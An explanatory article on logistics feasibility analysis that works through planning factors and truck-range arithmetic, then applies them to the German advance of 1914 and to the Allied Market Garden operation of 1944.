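# Logistics feasibility analysis of military plans and AI scenarios

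## What does a logistics feasibility analysis calculate?

A logistics feasibility analysis compares what a plan needs, by place and date, with what factories can produce and transport can deliver there by then. Military staffs make the comparison before a campaign to learn whether the troops will have food, fuel and ammunition at each stage. Historians make it afterwards, with fuller records, to judge whether a failed plan could have worked. They have argued, for example, that the German offensive of 1914 and the Allied plans of September 1944 required more supplies than could be transported. The same method can be used to check any plan that depends on making and moving things by a date. That includes many AI scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how artificial intelligence might develop. In some of them, data centres, power plants and robot factories are built very quickly.

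*Supplying War*, published in 1977 by the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, made such calculations central to campaign history. The second edition, van Creveld (2004), covers campaigns from Gustavus Adolphus in the seventeenth century to Rommel and Patton in the twentieth, and examines how each army moved and supplied itself. One reviewer, a major in the office of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended it above all to officers used to moving units "with the stroke of a grease pencil".

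### What an arrow leaves out

A campaign plan often starts as a map with arrows that show the direction and objective of each advance, and a date beside the tip that sets its pace. A 400-kilometre advance is almost as easy to draw as a 100-kilometre one, and at this stage the officer has not yet worked out the weight of supplies, the number of vehicles or the hours of driving it would require.

A logistics feasibility analysis calculates the weight of supplies a force needs. By early 1916, the British army had worked out a standard daily load for an infantry division in France, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The load filled twenty railway wagons. Five held food for the soldiers, and twice as many held supplies for the division's own transport: four wagons of forage, five of oats and one of petrol. The other five held coal or coke, mail, ordnance stores, vehicle spares and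 miscellaneous goods. The load did not include ammunition, which headquarters planned separately because the amount changed with the fighting.

Twenty wagons per division per day is a planning factor, an assumed rate of use from which a staff computes total needs. Henry Eccles, an American admiral who organised the building and supply of advanced bases in the central Pacific during the Second World War and later ran the logistics course at the Naval War College, wrote one of the standard accounts of how to use planning factors. In *Logistics in the National Defense*, Eccles (1959) describes a "three-factor method" in which the planner multiplies an activity factor, a conversion factor and a judgment factor. The activity factor is the quantity that determines the need, such as the number of men for rations or the hours of running for fuel. The conversion factor turns that activity into barrels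 or tons per day. The judgment factor adjusts the result for conditions that differ from the standard ones, as they almost always did in Eccles's experience. For example, using invented numbers, 20,000 men who each need 2 kilograms of food a day need 40 tons in total, and a planner who expects hard marching in the cold might multiply by 1.1 and ask for 44.

The method is only as good as its factors. Eccles thought some of the factors in use were quite accurate and others were "hardly better than wild guesses". He warned planners not to use a factor unless they knew the circumstances in which its data had been collected.

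### The chain from port to front

Supplies travel along a line of communication, the route of ports, railways and roads that links an army to its base. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) also includes air routes. In France the British assembled most of each division's load at a base port, added the last wagons at a regulating station inland, and sent two divisions' loads forward as one train of forty wagons. The train stopped at the railhead, the forward point where supplies leave the railway and go on by wagon or truck.

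Other supply lines were much more complicated. For the East African campaign of the same war, 1914-1918-online describes one British route that ran from Durban by ship to Beira, by smaller steamer to Chinde, by river boat up the Zambezi, by rail to Blantyre, overland by wagon, truck or porter to Lake Nyasa, and then 200 miles up the lake by ship. This brought the goods only to the equivalent of a base port in France. Workers had to unload and reload the goods at each change of transport, and goods could pile up there.

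Every link in a supply chain, such as a port, railway, road or factory, has a throughput, the amount it can move or produce in a given time. For vehicles, throughput depends on turnaround, the time a vehicle takes to load, drive out, unload and return. Increasing throughput usually involves a lead time, the delay between ordering something and having it in use. For example, trucks that take sixty days to arrive can't help supply an offensive that will end in thirty days.

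With these terms the calculation goes in a fixed order:

1. List the forces and what they will be doing on each date. A division on the attack fires far more than a division at rest.
2. Multiply by the planning factors to get the tons that each place needs each day.
3. Work out the throughput of every link between the base and that place, on that date.
4. Find the smallest. However much the other links can carry, no more than this arrives.
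5. Subtract what arrives from what the force needs, day by day, and let stocks cover the gap for as long as they last. The result is a shortfall with a date on it.

The fourth step identifies the binding constraint, the limit that determines how much the whole supply line can deliver. Relaxing any other limit changes nothing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a port can land 12,000 tons a day, the railway behind it can carry 9,000, the crews at the railhead can unload 7,000, and the trucks beyond it can deliver 2,200. The army gets 2,200 tons a day, and a second port would add nothing. Twice as many trucks would double the delivery, and three times as many would bring it to 6,600 tons, but a fourth fleet of the same size would add only 400 because the unloading crews would become the constraint. An analyst therefore has to redo the calculation after every improvement.

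The British army in France had a similar problem. Its strength grew from roughly 1.6 million to just over 2 million men between 1917 and 1918. According to 1914-1918-online, this growth cannot account for the far steeper rise in the number of shells it fired. The encyclopedia attributes that rise to the reorganisation of the lines of communication after they nearly broke down during the Somme offensive of 1916. If that is right, transport had been limiting the rate of fire, and more guns or gunners would not have raised it much.

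Eccles's own procedure, which he drew up for naval staffs, follows much the same sequence and adds two practical steps. First, after the initial estimate of needs, logistics and operations officers together correct it for distance, weather and what the enemy can do. Before the invasion of Okinawa in 1945, the staff initially expected, based on data from earlier Pacific landings, to need little of the oil that ships burn to make smoke screens. Then Eccles learned on a visit to Washington that heavy use of smoke had protected the fleet off Normandy from German aircraft, and the staff greatly raised its estimate. The fleet still ran short because kamikaze attacks went on for so long. Second, the staff picks out the critical items, those whose absence would endanger the operation, and leaves everything else until the detailed plan. A large operation needs many thousands of items, and a commander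 who has to decide within a week cannot wait for the staff to calculate them all.

### Trucks, distance and loading time

The link between railhead and front deserves its own formula, because it is the one whose throughput falls as the plan succeeds. A port lands as much on the twentieth day of an advance as on the first. A truck fleet delivers less each day, since every trip is longer:

tons per day = trucks × share in service × payload × daily driving distance ÷ (2 × distance to the front)

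The factor of 2 accounts for the return trip. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 trucks, with 80 per cent in service, each carrying 5 tons and driving 500 kilometres a day. When the front is 100 kilometres from the railhead, each truck makes two and a half round trips a day and the fleet delivers 10,000 tons. At 400 kilometres, it delivers 2,500 tons. If a division needs 650 tons a day, a planning factor from the Allied campaign of 1944, the fleet can supply about fifteen divisions at 100 kilometres and fewer than four at 400.

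This version overstates what the fleet can deliver because it assumes that trucks load and unload instantly. Suppose the 500 kilometres represents twenty hours of work at 25 kilometres an hour, with relief drivers, and each round trip also takes four hours in queues and at loading points. At a distance of 100 kilometres, a round trip then takes twelve hours instead of eight, and deliveries drop by a third, from 10,000 tons to about 6,700. At 400 kilometres, it takes thirty-six hours instead of thirty-two, and deliveries drop by a ninth, to about 2,200. Better loading arrangements therefore help most when the front is close. At longer distances, driving takes up nearly all the time, and the remaining remedies are more trucks, bigger trucks or a railhead further forward.

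The remaining terms in the formula are less reliable than they look. The share of trucks in service tends to fall as they wear out, and long hauls wear them out faster. A daily distance of 500 kilometres is possible only if the roads can take the traffic in both directions. A payload of 5 tons is possible only if the cargo is dense enough to reach that weight before it fills the truck. Because the terms are multiplied together, a planner who overestimates three of them by 20 per cent each promises about 70 per cent more than will arrive.

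### Why a carrier has a maximum range

Carriers also consume part of what they carry. Suppose a pack horse carries 100 kilograms, needs 10 kilograms of fodder a day and walks 25 kilometres a day through country with no grazing. If the destination is 50 kilometres away, the round trip takes four days, so the horse eats 40 kilograms and delivers 60. If it is 100 kilometres away, the horse eats 80 kilograms and delivers 20. At 125 kilometres, it eats the whole load and delivers nothing. In general, the amount delivered falls to zero at a distance equal to the payload divided by twice what the carrier consumes per kilometre.

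Adding horses does not extend this limit, because each new horse also eats its own load. Grazing along the route and setting up depots do extend it, but depots require much more fodder because the horses that stock them must also eat. The British division's supplies reflected the same problem. Ten of its twenty wagons went to forage, oats and petrol, on a front where the railway had already done most of the carrying.

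This problem barely affects motor trucks. If a truck burns 0.3 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, the round trip to a front 400 kilometres away uses 240 kilograms, about 5 per cent of a 5-ton load. The front would have to be over 8,000 kilometres away for fuel to use up the whole load. The invented fleet burns at most 120 tons a day, which adds to what the railway must bring forward but is less than a fifth of what one division needs.

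Time limits trucks much sooner. Beyond a certain distance, a given fleet cannot make enough trips to supply a given force, and this is the range that matters to a plan. Ten divisions need 6,500 tons a day. By the simple formula, the 1,000 trucks can supply them out to 154 kilometres, or 104 kilometres when loading time is included. The same trucks could deliver a single division's 650 tons a day at nearly 1,500 kilometres, if they lasted. How far an army can go therefore depends on how much of it is going. Unlike the horse's range, this range grows with the number of carriers, which is why the number of trucks an army has on a particular date matters so much in disputes about motorised campaigns.

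### Impossible, risky or late

The ten divisions now advance 20 kilometres a day from the railhead towards an objective 400 kilometres away. Under the plan, they reach it on day 20. The figures below are also invented, and they allow for loading time.

| Day | Distance from railhead | Trucks deliver (tons a day) | Divisions need (tons a day) | Shortfall (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 km | 6,667 | 6,500 | none |
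| 10 | 200 km | 4,000 | 6,500 | 2,500 |
| 15 | 300 km | 2,857 | 6,500 | 3,643 |
| 20 | 400 km | 2,222 | 6,500 | 4,278 |

The shortfall that begins on day 6 has no visible effect at first, because the divisions can draw on the stocks they carry. If they started with three days' supply (19,500 tons), the daily shortfalls use it up during day 14, about 280 kilometres out. The attackers have then reached their culminating point, after which an advancing force is too weak or badly supplied to keep attacking.

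The idea of a culminating point comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Roh (1988), in *Operational Pause vs. Offensive Culmination*, stresses that it depends on the two sides' relative strength, so the point moves further away if the defender is collapsing and closer if the defender is falling back on reserves. Tonnage is only one input to that balance, but it is the one a staff can compute in advance.

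Such a table can support three different verdicts, which people who argue about campaigns often confuse. The plan as written, with ten divisions fully supplied at 400 kilometres on day 20, is impossible, because once the stocks are gone, even skilful handling of the trucks cannot close a gap of 4,278 tons a day.

If the objective is closer, at 260 kilometres, the divisions reach it on day 13 with about 2,100 tons left, roughly a third of one day's needs. The plan is now possible only with risk. It works if the enemy blows no bridges, the trucks keep running and something at the objective, such as a working port or a surrender, ends the shortage at once. Any delay of a day or so would leave ten divisions without supplies, facing the enemy's remaining forces.

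Another option is to keep the objective and give up the date. Suppose railway troops can restore 10 kilometres of track a day, and the railway behind them can carry the load. On day 30 the railhead is 300 kilometres forward, the front at 400 kilometres is again only 100 kilometres beyond it, and the trucks can deliver everything the ten divisions need. The plan is possible, but later. NATO calls the halt this involves an operational pause, a deliberate, temporary stop to certain activities to avoid the culminating point and rebuild combat power. Roh similarly describes a commander who spends part of his resources on sustaining the force, and so advances more slowly but postpones culmination. The delay also gives the defender ten more days, a disadvantage that no transport table includes.

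Eccles wrote that when the logistics do not fit, the commander can change the plan's timing or scope, or abandon it. His example of a change in timing is the Allied landing in southern France in 1944, which planners first meant to coincide with the landing in Normandy. They did not have enough landing craft or aircraft for both, so the southern landing waited until these could be spared from Normandy. A change in scope for the invented army would be to send three divisions to the 400-kilometre line on day 20, about as many as 2,222 tons a day can supply.

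Eccles would have objected to calling even the first verdict arithmetic. He complained that "feasibility" and "calculated risk" were surrounded by more "ignorance and superstition" than any other words in the military vocabulary. He held that both ultimately depend on how much risk and hardship a commander is willing to impose on his own forces, and wrote that "there are no absolute or arbitrary limits." He also quoted Admiral Ernest King, the wartime head of the US Navy, who insisted that calculating a risk was more than figuring the odds and could not be reduced to a formula.

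There is much truth in this, but it applies more to needs than to throughput. A division can leave its heavy guns behind, live partly off the country and fight for a while on much less than 650 tons a day. A commander can overload trucks and exhaust drivers, but he cannot produce more vehicles within days. The arithmetic can narrow the question. Ten divisions at 400 kilometres would each have to live on 222 tons a day, about a third of the planning factor. Whether they could still attack on that is a matter of military judgment and depends heavily on the enemy they face. A historian who calls a plan impossible should state the ration he has assumed and whether the plan would still be impossible with a smaller one.

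Present-day doctrine gives the staff a larger part in the decision than Eccles did. Under NATO's manual, planners draft several courses of action and test each one before the commander chooses. A course is feasible if it is possible "given the time, space and resources likely to be available" and fits the operating environment. It is acceptable if the likely gains are worth the casualties and other costs. Planners must adjust or reject any option that fails a test, and must not present it to the commander. They then assess the risks of the remaining options by likelihood and impact. American doctrine defines feasibility in nearly the same words. The December 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for joint planning, treats a course of action as feasible if it can accomplish the mission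 within the established limits of time, space and resources.

Separating "can we?" from "is it worth it?" makes the analysis clearer, but it carries a danger that Eccles's version does not. A staff uses its own planning factors to screen out infeasible options, so the commander may never learn that a bold plan failed on an assumed requirement of 650 tons when 450 might have been enough. The Joint Chiefs state in all their doctrine that it is official advice and that the commander's judgment is paramount, a reservation Eccles would have approved of. The word "likely" in NATO's test also leaves room for argument. Trucks already in the park are available, but trucks on order, a port still in enemy hands and a railway that the retreating enemy may wreck are available only with some probability, and a plan can pass or fail depending on which of them the planner counts.

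## Could the German armies of 1914 have been supplied as far as their plan required?

In August 1914 Germany assembled seven armies by rail on its western border and sent the northern ones in a wide turn through Belgium into France. First Army, under General Alexander von Kluck, was on the outside of the turn and had the furthest to march. The debate about whether the campaign was possible is therefore largely about First Army.

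The idea came from Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff from 1891 to 1906. France had fortified its border with Germany from Belfort to Verdun. Schlieffen's memorandum on a war against France, *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, proposed going round these fortresses to the north. A very strong right wing would cross Belgium and part of the Netherlands, enter northern France and keep outflanking the French on their left, pushing their army east towards its own fortresses and Switzerland. If the French made a stand behind the Oise, the Marne or the Seine, part of the right wing would have to march round the west and south of Paris.

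Davie's *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* sets out the timetable for First Army. Liège, the Belgian fortress on the Meuse, was expected to fall on 16 August, fifteen days after mobilisation began. First Army then had seven days to cover the 100 kilometres to Brussels, or about 15 kilometres a day. It had nine more days to cover the 220 kilometres from Brussels through Lille to Abbeville, near the mouth of the Somme, which meant about 24 kilometres a day. The army was due at Évreux, west of Paris, on 7 September.

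### A disputed plan with missing divisions

Historians disagree about whether this was Germany's plan in 1914. Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army major, started the dispute in 1999 by arguing that it was not. In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, a summary of his case, he points out that Schlieffen's memorandum required 96 divisions, when Germany had 72 in 1906 and put only 68 on the western front in 1914. He concludes that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a larger army. Part of the gap is explicit in the memorandum, which calls for at least eight new army corps, or about sixteen divisions, to be raised after mobilisation.

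Terence Holmes, who has written several replies to Zuber, takes the memorandum more seriously as military reasoning, but stresses that Schlieffen meant it for a war in which Russia stayed out. On his reading, it does not contain the famous six-week deadline. Gerhard Gross, a German military historian, agrees that the memorandum was not an operational plan. But he found from surviving copies of German deployment orders and Schlieffen's papers that Schlieffen did aim to envelop the French on French soil, and that his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept that emphasis. Most scholars have sided against Zuber. The evidence is thin on all sides because, as *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) explains, the archive that held the papers restricted access to them between the wars, and an Allied air raid destroyed it in 1945.

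Because of this dispute, a feasibility analysis has to test two different advances. One is the advance Moltke ordered, which passed east of Paris with the troops he had. The other is the march round Paris in the memorandum, with troops that Germany never raised. The march round Paris is much harder, so a verdict on it may not apply to Moltke's advance.

### Was there room on the roads?

The British historian John Keegan argued in 1998 that the plan in the memorandum failed for lack of road space, even without considering supplies. He based his analysis on the army corps, which normally had two infantry divisions with their guns and supply columns. According to Davie, a typical corps in 1914 had 44,600 men, 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles.

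In Keegan's calculation, a corps on a single road stretches over 29 kilometres. Troops can march at most about 32 kilometres in a day, so when the head of the column halts in the evening, the tail is still close to where the head set out that morning. Using several roads shortens each column, but parallel roads lay one to two kilometres apart. With thirty corps on a 300-kilometre front, each corps had 10 kilometres, which might contain seven roads. Keegan judged that this was too few for the tails to close up by nightfall, and that adding troops to the right wing was therefore pointless.

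Keegan applied the same reasoning to the eight extra corps. Schlieffen wanted as many of them as the railways could carry "on or behind the army's right wing". Keegan objected that the trains would take them only as far as the frontier. From there they would have to walk to Paris, further and faster than the corps in front of them, on roads that those corps already filled. A decisive victory required about 200,000 more men, and the roads had no room for them.

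The general point is sound, but Keegan's averages do not prove it. Seven roads would divide a 29-kilometre column into seven columns of about 4 kilometres, and the tail of each would arrive about an hour after the head. The roads would have constrained the army only if most of them were unusable for heavy guns and loaded wagons, or converged at bridges and towns. That is plausible, but the relevant figure would then be the number of good roads rather than their average spacing.

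The memorandum itself provides better support for Keegan's conclusion. Schlieffen wanted eight corps and five cavalry divisions to cross the Meuse below Liège on five roads. At Keegan's figure of 29 kilometres per corps, the eight corps would make 232 kilometres of column, or 46 kilometres on every road, even without the cavalry. A column that long needs almost a day and a half to pass a given point. The columns were probably even longer, because Keegan's figure can hardly include all of a corps's supply wagons. If 2,550 vehicles shared 29 kilometres, each vehicle and its team would have 11 metres, with no space left for the infantry.

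Moltke then narrowed the bottleneck by deciding to respect Dutch neutrality, partly so that Germany could keep trading through the Netherlands in wartime. The 600,000 men of First and Second Armies therefore had to pass through a gap 19 kilometres wide and lost the use of the railways around Maastricht.

A queue at a river crossing delays a marching army once, by a few days. After that the roads spread out and the columns can advance on a wider front. In the terms of the previous section, the extra corps were possible but late. The delay would have mattered less for them than for other corps, because Schlieffen gave six of the eight the last job in the campaign, encircling Paris from the west and south. Keegan's argument is stronger against a quick victory than against the men ever arriving. It also leaves out what they would have eaten on the way, in country that two armies had just stripped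 of food.

Moltke put more than one corps on some roads. Van Creveld found that the resulting congestion threw the supply columns behind the front into disorder from the first days, and that the army never corrected this.

### Railheads, wagons and trucks

Van Creveld's (2023) argument is about what reached the troops once they were past the bottleneck. *The wheel that broke*, the chapter of *Supplying War* on 1914, begins with the growth of armies. France had fewer than 500,000 trained men to call on in 1870 and more than four million in 1914, although its population had grown by less than a tenth. The baggage grew as well. According to Davie, a German infantry battalion went to war in 1870 with 4 wagons and 20 horses. In 1914 it took 15 wagons, four of them field kitchens, and 48 horses.

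Armies of this size depended on railways in a way earlier armies had not. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* (2021) explains that the Germans could take most of their food from the countryside but could not forage enough shells, fuel and spare parts. Those had to come from Germany, and the Belgians and French blew up track and bridges as they withdrew.

The Germans had prepared for the Belgian demolitions. Schlieffen had correctly predicted many of them, including some of those that caused the longest delays, and the army had railway troops trained and equipped to repair the lines. *The Schlieffen War Plan* (Petersen 2008), a study by a US Marine Corps logistics officer that relies heavily on van Creveld, reports that the planners apparently counted on four railway lines for the five armies of the right wing. First Army's line ran through Liège, Louvain, Brussels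 and Cambrai.

On van Creveld's account, the trains did fairly well. Damage to the railways was worse than expected overall, but much lighter in the areas of First and Second Armies. Each army needed at least six trains a day, and these arrived even where three armies had to share one line. The difficulty was that the troops advanced faster than the repair crews could move the railhead forward. By the Battle of the Marne, which began on 5 September, all but one of the German armies had gone too far beyond it.

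Horse-drawn wagons could not close such a gap. Petersen gives their normal day's march as 12 miles, about 19 kilometres, while the infantry was covering 22 kilometres a day. Even on an empty road, a loaded wagon would have fallen another 3 kilometres behind the troops every day, and the real roads were full. David Stahel, a historian of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, wrote in 2009 that the armies of the right wing were about 100 kilometres from the nearest railhead by the time they were east of Paris, and that their wagons needed a week for the round trip. At 19 kilometres a day, those 200 kilometres would take more than ten days, so finishing in a week would have meant driving the horses well beyond their normal pace.

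The remaining option was the army's heavy motor companies, which Moltke had created before the war after supply exercises and a study by his railway specialist, Wilhelm Groener, suggested there would be supply problems. *Trucks*, a short account of German motor transport, describes a standard column of seventeen trucks. Each truck carried 4 metric tons and pulled a trailer with 2 more, so the column moved 102 tons at about 30 kilometres an hour. A heavy horse-drawn column needed 62 wagons to move about half as much. A round trip to a point 100 kilometres from the railhead would take a truck column about seven hours of driving, plus time for loading and a fuel stop.

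The German army had too few trucks, and many of them broke down. Germany had only 9,639 registered trucks in 1914, and the army mobilised about 4,000 motor vehicles of every kind, including staff cars. Drivers worked around the clock and spare parts ran short. Petersen reports that nearly 60 per cent of the motor vehicles had broken down by the time of the Battle of the Marne. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, the staff gave ammunition priority over all other supplies, including petrol, so drivers often could not find fuel for the trucks that were supposed to carry the ammunition.

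### What First Army's horses ate

Fodder was the largest single item. First Army had 84,000 horses, and Petersen gives their daily requirement as nearly two million pounds, or about 900 metric tons. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a slightly lower figure of 840 tons a day, based on the standard ration of 10 kilograms per horse. The army's 260,000 men needed only 555 tons of rations a day.

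Suppose First Army had tried to bring 900 tons of fodder a day from a railhead 100 kilometres back:

- With trucks, it would have needed nine full motor columns every day (900 ÷ 102 = 8.8), which is 153 trucks with their trailers, each making one trip. With 60 per cent of the trucks out of action, it would have had to own over 380 to keep 153 running. That is almost a tenth of all the motor vehicles that the German army mobilised, to carry one kind of supply to one army.
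- With wagons, it would have needed about 17 heavy columns to arrive each day. If a round trip took a week, that meant some 117 columns and more than 7,200 wagons on the road at once. Even with only two horses to a wagon, their teams would have eaten another 145 tons a day.

Neither version leaves any transport for shells. According to Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2020), van Creveld concluded that feeding the horses from bases in Germany would have been impossible, and the calculation supports his conclusion. The high command instead ordered commanders to feed their horses off the land.

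The country was rich and the harvest had just come in, but much of the grain was still green, and many horses that ate it fell ill and died. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, some artillery horses reportedly died before they even crossed into Belgium. The cavalry suffered most. Its divisions moved from one army's area to another and had no regular source of supply, so they had to beg the nearest corps for supplies. Petersen mentions one cavalry division that had to leave the line because its horses were exhausted and starving. Heavy guns fell behind for the same reason.

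A rough estimate shows that First Army nevertheless got most of its supplies by living off the land. Petersen puts the needs of a German corps at nearly 300 tons a day. First Army's 260,000 men were equivalent to almost six typical corps, so they needed about 1,750 tons. Food and fodder at the standard rations made up about 1,400 tons, or four-fifths of the total. If the countryside could provide all the food and fodder, the army had to bring up only some 350 tons a day, mainly ammunition. Four motor columns could carry that in one trip, and a fleet of about 150 trucks would have been enough to keep the necessary 60 on the road. The 350-ton figure is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If the true total was a tenth higher, the trucks had to bring half as much again. Heavy fighting would also increase the load. But living off the land explains how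 an army whose transport was breaking down could keep going for three weeks.

### What the armies managed

Schlieffen had expected hardly any lack of food in Belgium and northern France, and thought that, under enough pressure, the inhabitants would import whatever they could not supply themselves. The campaign proved him right about food. Van Creveld agreed, though he thought that Schlieffen had otherwise behaved "like an ostrich" about supply.

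The marching also went according to plan. The table compares First Army's planned and actual progress along its route from Liège, using Davie's dates and distances.

| Date | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Brussels, 100 km | Mons, 155 km |
| 30 August | on the way to Abbeville | Cantigny, 320 km |
| 1 September | Abbeville, 320 km | on the way to the Marne |
| 5 September | on the way to Évreux | the Marne, 430 km |

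First Army had thus marched 320 kilometres by 30 August, two days ahead of the timetable. It averaged 21 to 22 kilometres a day over the twenty days to the Marne, almost exactly the 22 set by German field regulations, and fought the British at Mons and Le Cateau on the way. The German offensive of March 1918, by comparison, advanced 60 kilometres in fifteen days.

Davie also notes that First Army reached Chantilly, north of Paris, about five days before the plan would have brought any German army there. It arrived early because it took a shorter route than planned. The plan had Second Army at Chantilly and First Army about 150 kilometres further west. The distances marched are therefore better evidence than the places reached. They show that infantry could march at the speed the plan required, but not that it could have done so on the outer route, where the railway would have had further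 to follow.

Historians differ most about ammunition. Van Creveld concluded that enough of it came forward and that no German unit lost an engagement because it lacked supplies. In his account, there were "hungry days" and the army worked its horses to death, but supply did not cause the defeat on the Marne. Stahel describes the armies of the right wing as disastrously short of ammunition and holds that the offensive had passed its culminating point before the battle began. The two positions are partly compatible, because an army can have enough shells to fight today's battle and still be too worn down to keep attacking for another fortnight. But they conflict on how much ammunition the armies had, and the records that might settle the question are missing. Van Creveld noted that nobody knows how much food and ammunition the troops used at particular times and places, how many trains ran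 through Belgium, what they carried, or how much of it reached the front.

Petersen goes further than either of them. He blames the plan's strategic failure on its logistics and writes that the countryside was "not remotely capable" of supporting the right wing. His evidence on the horses and trucks is good, but the right wing advanced 430 kilometres to the Marne, which it could not have done if the land had been unable to support it.

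The defeat has other explanations that do not depend on supply. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, pulled his armies back in time and used the intact railways behind him to build up a new force around Paris. Holmes adds that Moltke had too few troops. Schlieffen had calculated that he needed 33½ corps to pin the French between Verdun and Paris while also going round the capital, and Moltke had 22 on that front. On this view, the right wing was too weak to do what the plan required, however well supplied it was.

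### If they had won on the Marne

Van Creveld's second conclusion is the stronger one for a feasibility analysis. He wrote that if the Germans had won on the Marne, lagging railheads, a lack of fodder and exhaustion would have prevented much of a pursuit. The railway troops could have repaired the lines quickly only in First Army's area, and the armies further east could not have been supplied.

The memorandum required much more than a pursuit. According to Zuber, the General Staff drew the map that accompanies it only in 1911. The map shows the march as far as the Somme, on day 31 of mobilisation, and allows no time for going around Paris. He guesses that this would have taken at least another twenty days, until day 51. Twenty days at the regulation pace is about 440 kilometres, more than First Army had covered between Liège and the Marne. The march would have depended on horses that were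 already dying and a truck fleet of which less than half still ran.

Supply from the land would also have begun to fail at this stage, because an army surrounding a city eats everything nearby within days, while a marching army reaches fresh barns and fields every evening. Schlieffen planned to put six corps around the west and south of Paris and to attack the rest of the French line "as in a siege", with troops who would dig in, advance and dig in again. At 300 tons a corps, the six corps alone would have needed 1,800 tons a day. A moving army might have found four-fifths of that locally, but these corps would soon have needed nearly all of it from the railhead, along with far more shells than a marching army uses. Carrying 1,800 tons a day takes about 300 working trucks making one trip each, which would have required a fleet of 750 at the breakdown rate of early September. The transport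 that could barely keep First Army moving could not have supplied a besieging force unless the railway had come up close behind it.

The evidence supports the claim that the German right wing could be supplied as far as the Marne, but could not have continued at the same pace to a decisive victory. It reached the Marne with food from the land, a modest flow of ammunition and no reserve against bad luck. Beyond the Marne, the armies would have had to stop until the railways caught up, perhaps briefly for First Army and for longer further east. This is a narrower claim than the common one that the German plan was logistically impossible.

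Schlieffen's plan was unusually sensitive to such a delay. The French were falling back on their own depots and working railways while the Germans moved away from theirs, so each day of waiting would have helped the French more. Schlieffen himself warned that if the French got away behind the Marne and the Seine, the result would be "an endless war". He also warned that in marching round Paris the Germans would find that "we are too weak to continue operations in this direction".

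## Was Market Garden, or a drive on to Berlin, within the Allies' supply in 1944?

In September 1944 American, British and Canadian armies were close to Germany's western border after chasing a beaten enemy across France and Belgium. They had trucks, whereas Kluck's army had relied on horses, but they too had outrun their railways. They were also far ahead of the forecasts in Overlord, the invasion plan. Most of their supplies were still in Normandy, up to 800 kilometres behind the front. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, had to decide which armies would receive the little that trucks and trains could bring forward.

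Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the British and Canadian armies of 21st Army Group, wanted nearly all of it for a single thrust in the north. Eisenhower preferred a broad front, on which the American armies of Omar Bradley's 12th Army Group would also advance to the Rhine. People still argue about whether Montgomery's way would have ended the war in 1944, and they often run together three plans with very different needs:

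- Market Garden, an airborne and ground attack to secure a Rhine crossing at Arnhem, about 100 kilometres ahead of the British front.
- A thrust to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, just across the Rhine.
- A thrust to Berlin, roughly 450 kilometres beyond the Rhine.

Montgomery's proposals changed between August and September 1944. In mid-August he proposed that about forty divisions advance north-east together. On 23 August he asked for at least twelve American divisions to join his own, with George Patton's Third Army halted to free supplies. On 4 September, as Roh recounts, he told Eisenhower that "one really powerful and full-blooded thrust toward Berlin" would probably end the war. Eisenhower rejected the drive on Berlin but agreed to Market Garden at a meeting in Brussels on 10 September.

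### Arnhem: aircraft and landing days

In the "Market" half of the operation, three airborne divisions and a Polish brigade would land by parachute and glider and seize the bridges on the road through Eindhoven and Nijmegen to Arnhem. In the "Garden" half, the British XXX Corps would drive up that road and reach Arnhem within 48 hours.

The Allies had 1,438 C-47 transports and 321 converted bombers for the landings, enough to carry only about 60 per cent of the force in one lift. The plan was to land some 34,600 men, so about 14,000 had to wait for a later flight. Martinez (2018), in *Operation Market Garden and Modern Airborne Insertion*, counts 1,544 transport aircraft and 478 gliders in the air on the first day, 17 September, and says the day's operations took about a quarter of the operational Allied bombers in Europe and a third of the fighters.

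Two lifts on the first day could have carried everyone. The Allies had flown two in a day in southern France a month earlier, with 45 more minutes of daylight and hardly any opposition. Lewis Brereton, the American general commanding the airborne army, refused to do the same this time because he thought he had too few ground crews at the airfields in England to refuel and repair so many aircraft between flights.

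The British 1st Airborne Division, at the far end of the route, suffered most from the delay. It landed up to 13 kilometres from the Arnhem bridge, and some of the troops who landed on the first day had to stay behind to guard the landing zones for the next lift. Fog then delayed that lift by about three hours. Little more than a battalion reached the north end of the bridge.

The division also depended on supplies from the air. About 450 aircraft set out on supply drops between 19 and 21 September, and 64 of them did not return. On the 19th the crews aimed for the planned dropping point, which the Germans held, because the division could not get word to the crews to drop elsewhere. On the 20th the troops recovered about a third of the rations they needed. The Allies had enough supplies and aircraft, but German troops kept the division from collecting much of what was dropped.

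### Arnhem: one road and borrowed trucks

XXX Corps had about 20,000 vehicles to send up a single road with two narrow lanes, parts of which were raised above ground too soft to drive on. The vehicles moved in one direction only, and by daylight. If one passed every five seconds, all 20,000 would take almost 28 hours to pass any point on the road, or more than two days of September daylight. The leading tanks could still reach Arnhem on time, but much of the corps would arrive well after them, and any breakdown, blown bridge or ambush would hold up everything behind it.

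The staff had allowed for this by loading supplies onto the fighting units' own vehicles. The ground divisions carried six days' supplies, twice the usual ammunition for their field guns, and enough petrol for at least 240 kilometres. By 19 September the traffic was so heavy that normal supply up the road was impossible, and the corps lived on what it had brought. German troops cut the road on the 22nd. When it reopened under fire the next day, the British sent ten vehicles through every ten minutes, a twelfth of the rate assumed above. The Germans cut it again on the 24th. By then the corps was also drawing 120,000 rations a day from a German food store it had captured at Oss.

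Much of the transport behind this effort had come from other formations. Montgomery's staff had immobilised a British corps west of the Seine for about two weeks so that its vehicles could carry supplies for the others. They had also taken most of the trucks that worked the beaches and ports, and used up stocks in Normandy while less came ashore. These measures, along with some new units from Britain, raised the number of transport companies serving the British Second Army from 6 to 39. The British could have had more transport, but about 1,400 of their three-ton trucks had defective pistons, and so did the replacement engines. Those trucks could have carried 4,200 tons in one trip.

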